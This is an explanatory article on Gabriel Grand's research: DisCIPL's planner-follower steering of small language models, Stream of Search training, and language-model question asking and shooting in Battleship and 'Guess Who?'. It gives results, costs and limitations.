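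To judge how well a text reads, DisCIPL uses two prompts. The follower writes from a prompt that contains the task, but the weights also depend on a general prompt that asks only for a grammatical sentence that makes sense. For each word that the follower chooses, the weight changes as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w \cdot \frac{p_{\text{general}}(\text{word})}{p_{\text{task}}(\text{word})}$$

This lowers the weight of words that seem likely only because of the task. For an inserted word, the program multiplies the weight by the general probability alone. Suppose "Glasgow" has a probability of 0.02 after "The students at" and 0.00001 after "The big brown". If the two particles had equal weights before, the first now has 2,000 times the weight of the second.

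The program can also pass hints to the follower, such as how much of a shopping budget is left, and it ends with a function that checks the finished text.

The planner was GPT-4o from OpenAI, and the follower was Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Grand and colleagues tested them on sentences and paragraphs from COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with strict rules, and on four puzzles of their own. The puzzles were a poem of eight lines with eight words each, a grant abstract on elephants that avoids 17 obvious words, a list of brownie ingredients costing less than $18 in total, and a three-day itinerary for Singapore. The team gave the planner example programs for other kinds of task but not for the one it had to solve. For comparison, they also tested each model alone and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length in text before answering.

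"Correct" is the chance that an answer obeys all the rules. "Coherence" is a rating out of 10 that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, gives to all answers, including those that break the rules.

| System | Sentences: correct | Coherence | Paragraphs: correct | Coherence | Puzzles: correct | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4% | 9.00 | 60% | 7.78 | 8% | 8.72 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 9.08 | 87% | 9.27 | 25% | 9.40 |
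| DisCIPL, weights used only at the end | 87% | 5.30 | 80% | 6.25 | 38% | 5.65 |
| DisCIPL, with resampling | 81% | 5.71 | 88% | 7.45 | 42% | 6.38 |
| o1 | 95% | 7.66 | 99% | 8.82 | 82% | 9.00 |

Steering made a very weak model good at writing sentences under strict rules, where it far outperformed the planner that wrote its programs. On paragraphs, it only matched GPT-4o. The steered model followed instructions that Llama alone did not, but its prose was clumsier. Resampling restored some coherence, most clearly on paragraphs.

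Results varied widely by puzzle, which the averages don't show. DisCIPL wrote a correct poem in 70% of attempts and GPT-4o in 1%, but on the grant abstract DisCIPL succeeded in 20% and GPT-4o in 98%. DisCIPL beat o1 on the ingredients list, 50% to 40%, but scored lower on the other three puzzles. These figures are rough because there were only ten attempts per puzzle.

MIT EECS's December 2025 article *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks* describes DisCIPL's accuracy and coherence on the Glasgow request as similar to o1's. That description is more favorable than the paper's results for that type of task, where DisCIPL was 81% correct with a coherence of 4.68, against 98% and 6.48 for o1.

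### Cost and energy

The stronger argument for DisCIPL is its efficiency. According to MIT EECS, its reasoning was 40.1% shorter than o1's and it cost 80.2% less. A Python program is more compact than a long chain of reasoning in English, and the followers cost 1,000 to 10,000 times less per token than comparable reasoning models. The followers also run in parallel, while o1 generates its reasoning one token at a time.

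Grand gave energy use as a reason for the work. He told MIT EECS that "language models are consuming more energy as people use them more," and that people therefore need models that give accurate answers with as little computing as possible. The reported savings are in money and text length, which are only indirect evidence of energy savings.

Alane Suhr, an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who was not involved in the work, welcomed it as an alternative to the standard way of running language models, pointing to the shorter waiting times and smaller models. She also saw a chance to study how people can understand and control what models write, which she called "still a huge open problem".

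Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, o1 and Llama-3.2-1B. The results are good evidence that steering can greatly improve a small model, but they do not show that a steered small model would come close to a current large one, or that the savings would be the same. A newer planner might also write better programs. The quality of the programs accounted for much of DisCIPL's shortfall on the puzzles, where its score rose from 42% to 70% when the planner was given an expert's program for the same task.

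### Faulty programs and fuzzy preferences

A program can guarantee a rule only if the planner translates the rule correctly. Codex's translations had the same weakness in the tug-of-war example. Error messages helped the planner fix about half of the programs that failed at first. After three attempts, 2% to 6% of runs on COLLIE and 18% on the puzzles still ended in an error.

Some faults produce no error message. One program built a sentence of the required 102 characters and then added a punctuation mark, making 103. Another had to end a sentence with "Oxford". It converted each word the follower wrote to lower case before comparing it with "Oxford", so it never found a match and kept writing until it hit the length limit.

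DisCIPL had a subtler fault when a sentence had to contain three given words in any position. The planner tended to resample after every word. The general prompt doesn't include the required words, so they looked improbable, and resampling removed the particles that had just used one. As a result, using more than eight particles took more computing but lowered accuracy. DisCIPL scored 53% on this task, compared with 96% for GPT-4o alone. Resampling only after each particle has reached a required word avoids the problem.

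The checking functions were more reliable, and their results mostly matched the correct ones. But when the follower wrote whole sentences and the program only accepted or rejected them, only 11% were correct.

Rules about word counts or prices are easy to write as code, unlike a wish for a relaxed holiday or a moving poem. A program can use another language model to score such qualities, but the result is then limited by that model's judgment. The team plans to test DisCIPL on these fuzzy preferences. Grand also suggested extending it to mathematical reasoning, where answers are harder to verify.

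### Training search into the model

DisCIPL copies and drops partial texts, but a particle never returns to an earlier point to try again. Grand and colleagues noted that backtracking might suit some problems better. Grand had already worked with Kanishk Gandhi and Noah Goodman of Stanford on a different approach, in which the model itself learns to search. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Given 4, 6, 9 and 20 and a target of 50, one answer is (20 − 9) × 4 + 6.

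The team wrote out 500,000 searches as text, including wrong turns and backtracking, and trained a small language model on them from scratch. Only 57% of these searches found the answer. The team trained a second model on perfect solutions to the same 500,000 problems. On new problems with familiar targets, the model trained on searches solved 51%, while the model trained on perfect solutions solved 26%. After further training that rewarded correct answers, models trained on searches solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems.

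A model that searches in its own text needs no separate program, but it has to write out every dead end. A single Countdown search with five starting numbers instead of four can run to 60,000 tokens. The model can also make mistakes while searching, and the Countdown model averaged about two arithmetic errors per attempt. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) builds on this approach by inserting steps from the correct solution into failed searches and training the model on the result.

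## Agents that ask better questions, and Grand's present focus

Grand's latest project is about systems that have to find out facts for themselves by asking questions, whereas DisCIPL and the tug-of-war program work from what people tell them. His main collaborator on it is Valerio Pepe, who was at Harvard when they began and now works at OpenAI. Andreas and Tenenbaum are co-authors. The project uses Battleship, a game in which players search for ships hidden on a grid.

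### Choosing one question

*Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2024) builds on an experiment by Anselm Rothe, Brenden Lake and Todd Gureckis. Each player saw a grid of 36 tiles, some already uncovered, and had to think of one question that would help locate three ships. They could ask any question, as long as it could be answered in one word. The 40 players came up with 605 questions about 18 boards.

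To compare questions, Grand and Pepe's team calculated the expected information gain of each, which is how much uncertainty the answer removes on average:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(S) - \sum_{a} p(a \mid q)\, H(S \mid q, a)$$

S is the hidden board, a is a possible answer to the question q, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely boards have an entropy of 3 bits, because it takes three halvings to get down to one. A yes/no question that splits them four and four leaves 2 bits whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. A question whose answer is "yes" for only one of the eight gains 0.54 bits on average, since the answer will probably be "no" and leave seven boards. Questions with more possible answers can gain more. On one board, asking for the location of the red ship's top left tile gained 4.67 bits. A question gains nothing if its answer is already clear from the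 uncovered tiles.

In the team's method, called LIPS (language-informed program sampling), a language model writes several questions and translates each into a short program. The computer runs the programs on the boards that are still possible, calculates each question's expected information gain and keeps the one with the highest. *From Word Models to World Models* also used a language model to translate language into programs for a computer to run, but in LIPS the language model writes the questions too.

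People's questions yielded 1.27 bits of information on average, and 97% of them yielded some information. Single questions from GPT-4 averaged 0.77 bits, and those from CodeLlama, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.65. Among the questions that translated into working programs, a third of GPT-4's and 40% of CodeLlama's yielded no information. But when the computer picked the best of five questions, both models came close to the human average. With ten, they beat it, though people's best questions were still better than the models' best.

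Most of this improvement came from the selection step. GPT-4 made little use of the board when writing its questions. Describing the board in words helped somewhat, but a grid of characters or a picture was no better than leaving the board out. Even a hand-written grammar that assembled questions at random, averaging only 0.36 bits each, reached the human average after slightly more attempts. The language models' advantage was that their questions sounded more natural, partly because the prompt included questions people had asked about other boards. Without examples, GPT-4 fell back on yes/no questions such as "Is there a ship at 2-C?"

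Later that year, Grand, Pepe and colleagues' workshop paper *A Llama Sunk My Battleship!* (2024) emphasized that this method let CodeLlama perform as well as the much larger GPT-4.

### A game for two players

A single question is a limited test, because the player never has to use the answer. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, therefore designed a full game. They released the first version in October 2025 and gave an oral presentation of the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026. Grand and Pepe, who share first authorship, both worked on the models and the design of the human experiment, which Pepe ran.

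In this game, a captain starts with a blank grid of 64 tiles that hides four ships. On each turn, the captain either shoots at a tile or asks a question. A spotter, who sees the whole board, may answer only "yes" or "no". This rule prevents a strategy that was possible in principle in the earlier task, where a player could have asked for the position of every ship, run together into one long "word". The captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and the two players win together if they sink every ship.

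Between November 2024 and January 2025, 42 people recruited online played 126 games in 21 pairs, taking turns as captain. Each hit added 20 cents to a player's bonus and each miss took away 10. Pairs that asked more questions tended to shoot more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.68, although this may be because better players asked more questions.

The resulting dataset, BattleshipQA, includes 931 questions for which the team's annotators agreed on the right answer. The human spotters answered 92.5% of them correctly. About 59% of the questions can be answered from the board alone. Most of the others depend on what has happened in the game, such as "is it in either row c or e?", which followed a question about horizontal ships. A few are vague. When one captain asked "Is red close to green?", the spotter said no, but all the annotators thought the answer was yes.

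### When to ask and where to shoot

The computer captain uses sequential Monte Carlo, the method behind DisCIPL, to track where the ships might be. Each particle is a complete arrangement of ships, rather than a partly written text as in DisCIPL. There are about a billion possible arrangements, too many to test every question against them all, so the computer works with a sample.

It also allows for wrong answers. If the spotter is wrong with probability e, the computer multiplies the weight of every board that agrees with the answer by 1 − e, and the weight of every other board by e. A mistaken answer therefore makes the true board less likely without eliminating it. The expected information gain of a yes/no question becomes

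$$\text{EIG} = H\big(e + (1 - 2e)\,p\big) - H(e), \qquad H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

where p is the weighted share of boards on which the true answer is "yes". The first term is the uncertainty about what the spotter will say. The second is the part of it that comes from the spotter's mistakes, which reveals nothing about the ships. The team set e to 0.1. A question with p = 0.5 then gains about 0.53 bits, the most possible, and one with p = 0.1 gains about 0.21.

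The language model proposes up to ten questions, and the computer selects the one with the highest gain. To choose a shot, it adds up the weights of the boards that have a ship on each tile and picks the tile with the highest total. It then looks one turn ahead, and asks the question only if

$$0.95 \times (\text{expected chance of a hit after the answer}) > (\text{chance of a hit now})$$

where both sides assume the best available shot. The factor of 0.95 makes the captain slightly prefer to shoot now.

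Suppose a ship two tiles long is in a row of five. It can be on tiles 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 or 4–5, all equally likely, so the best shot has a 50% chance of hitting. The question "Is the whole ship on tiles 1 to 3?" is true for two of the four positions and gains 0.53 bits. If the answer is "yes", those two positions have a combined probability of 90%. Both include tile 2, so a shot there has a 90% chance of hitting. If the answer is "no", the same is true of tile 4. The captain asks the question because 0.95 × 90% is 85.5%, which is more than 50%.

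After a "yes", the captain could ask whether the ship covers tile 1. That question would gain almost the maximum information, but it wouldn't improve the next shot. Averaged over the two answers, the best shot would still have a 90% chance of hitting, or 85.5% after the discount. The captain therefore shoots at tile 2. This rule ignores benefits more than one turn away, because planning further ahead quickly takes too much computation.

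### Answering questions with code

The team tested 15 language models as spotters on the BattleshipQA questions. The models answered in four ways: directly, after reasoning in words, by writing a Python function that computes the answer from the board, and by reasoning first and then writing the function.

Reasoning and code together raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points over direct answers, compared with 6.3 points for reasoning alone. The weaker models gained the most. GPT-4o-mini rose from 52.5%, barely better than guessing, to 82.8%, and GPT-4.1 rose from 75.2% to 90.9%. GPT-5 was already at 92.4% and reached 94.0%, while o3 lost about a point.

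Questions that needed context or interpretation were harder for the models. GPT-4o's direct answers were right on 72.8% of the simple questions and 60.4% of the harder ones, while people scored 92.8% and 91.9%. Writing code to answer the questions narrowed the gap, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the models' best score on the harder questions, 90.0%. But a program still has to use one meaning for a vague word. For "Is red close to green?", one program counted the ships as close only if they touched.

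### Playing as captain

Grand and colleagues then had three language models play as captain, always with GPT-5 as the spotter. Each version played 54 games on the boards that people had used. The team compared finished games on the same board, rather than having the models play against people directly, and gave the win to whichever captain sank all the ships in fewer shots, using shooting accuracy to break ties.

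In the table, "selected questions" means that the computer chose among the model's questions, and "computed shots" means that it chose where to shoot.

| Captain | Win rate against people | Shots that hit | Questions per game | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 47% | 8.2 | 0.35 |
| Computed shots, no questions or language model | 46% | 46% | 0 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 8% | 26% | 14.9 | 0.24 |
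| Llama, selected questions | 11% | 28% | 14.8 | 0.47 |
| Llama, computed shots | 62% | 54% | 14.3 | 0.27 |
| Llama, both | 78% | 60% | 13.9 | 0.48 |
| Llama, both and looking ahead | 83% | 64% | 15.0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o alone | 20% | 31% | 14.1 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, both and looking ahead | 82% | 66% | 15.0 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 alone | 74% | 57% | 8.0 | 0.47 |

With all three methods, Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small Meta model, went from losing nearly every game to winning 82%, according to the paper's abstract. It also beat GPT-5 in 67% of games. Its 54 games cost $1.44, compared with about $144 for GPT-5. Those prices cover only the captain, and Llama also depended on GPT-5 to answer its questions.

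MIT EECS's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026) describes the models' main problem as coming up with useful questions. The results suggest that failing to use the answers was a bigger problem. Selecting better questions almost doubled the information Llama gained from each one, but raised its win rate only from 8% to 11%. Computing the shots while keeping Llama's original questions raised the win rate to 62%. Better questions helped more once the computer was working out what the answers implied, adding another 16 percentage points.

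The paper calls these results "superhuman", which here means better than the average recruit. The 42 players did not need any experience of Battleship, and Pepe told MIT EECS that expert players are still hard for all the models to beat. A captain that computes its shots and never asks questions was already about even with the recruits. Asking questions carried no penalty, and the full system used nearly all 15 in every game, while people used about eight.

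Looking ahead mainly changed the timing of questions. Without the one-turn rule, Llama tended to use up its questions at the start, before it had any hits to ask about. People and GPT-5 asked several early and saved some for later, and the rule moved Llama closer to that pattern.

The computer's help, with both selected questions and computed shots, raised GPT-5's win rate against people only from 74% to 76%. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already use effective versions of these strategies internally. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's results suggest that a stronger model would benefit mostly through lower costs.

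### From games to science

The team repeated the test with "Guess Who?", in which the player asks about features such as hats and hair color to identify a hidden character. They expanded the game to 100 characters and allowed eight yes/no questions followed by one guess. Eight correct answers can distinguish up to 256 characters, so the task is possible but leaves little room for wasted questions. Over 60 games with each method, selected questions and computed guesses raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate from 30% to 72%, and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. For GPT-4o, selecting the questions helped more than computing the guess, the reverse of its results in Battleship.

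Both games come with a complete list of what could be true, which scientific problems usually lack. In Battleship, people wrote the program that generates possible boards, and in "Guess Who?" the characters are all in the prompt. A chemist trying to identify an unknown compound has no such program, and a question that separates the listed possibilities well is no use if the right one is missing. In Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better*, Yuanqi Du, a researcher in AI for chemistry who was not involved in the work, called understanding the whole space of hypotheses "the hardest part". Chemical and biological samples are also harder to interpret than a Battleship board, according to the article. Pepe still expects the methods to carry over to scientific decisions. Grand and colleagues propose learning the simulator, for example by having a language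 model write it as code, as *From Word Models to World Models* did on a small scale.

Robert Hawkins, who had praised LILO and was by now at Stanford, told MIT EECS that the hardest problems for AI agents are turning out to be social, such as clearing up misunderstandings and adapting to different partners. In his view, agents need to calculate the best question but also need pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what someone intends from the context. Hawkins was not an author, but he is thanked in the paper for discussions and feedback.

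The human games illustrate what he meant. One spotter said that the orange ship was vertical when it wasn't, and the false answer led the captain to hit the green ship. In another game, a captain missed several times after a "yes" and wrote "you lied" in the next question. When the two swapped roles, the accused spotter used a question to explain that the answer had been true. The computer captain can't represent any of this because it assumes that every spotter makes random mistakes at the same fixed rate. It also always played with GPT-5, so its win rates are weak evidence of how it would do with a human partner. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating each spotter's reliability during play.

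### Grand's position and plans

MIT EECS still described Grand as a PhD student in June 2026. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists seven under *Grand, Gabriel*, the latest being the Battleship paper.

His public comments on what language models lack are mostly about asking questions and simulating the world. He told MIT EECS that developers have mainly optimized today's models to answer complex queries, and that it is less clear whether the models learn to ask good questions themselves. In his view, "asking informative questions depends on the ability to predict and simulate the world", and agents make discoveries more efficiently when they have access to a world model. The results for Llama and GPT-4o support this. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret, because its questions without an external simulator were as informative as Llama's with one. The model may simulate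 boards internally or find good questions some other way, and the experiments don't show which. Grand does not appear to have commented publicly on AI risk or governance.

The team wants to try the methods in settings with many more possibilities, and Andreas hopes to extend them to coding and mathematics. Training the models on simulated games might also help. Grand plans to have people and AI models play together to find out whether they do better as a team than apart.
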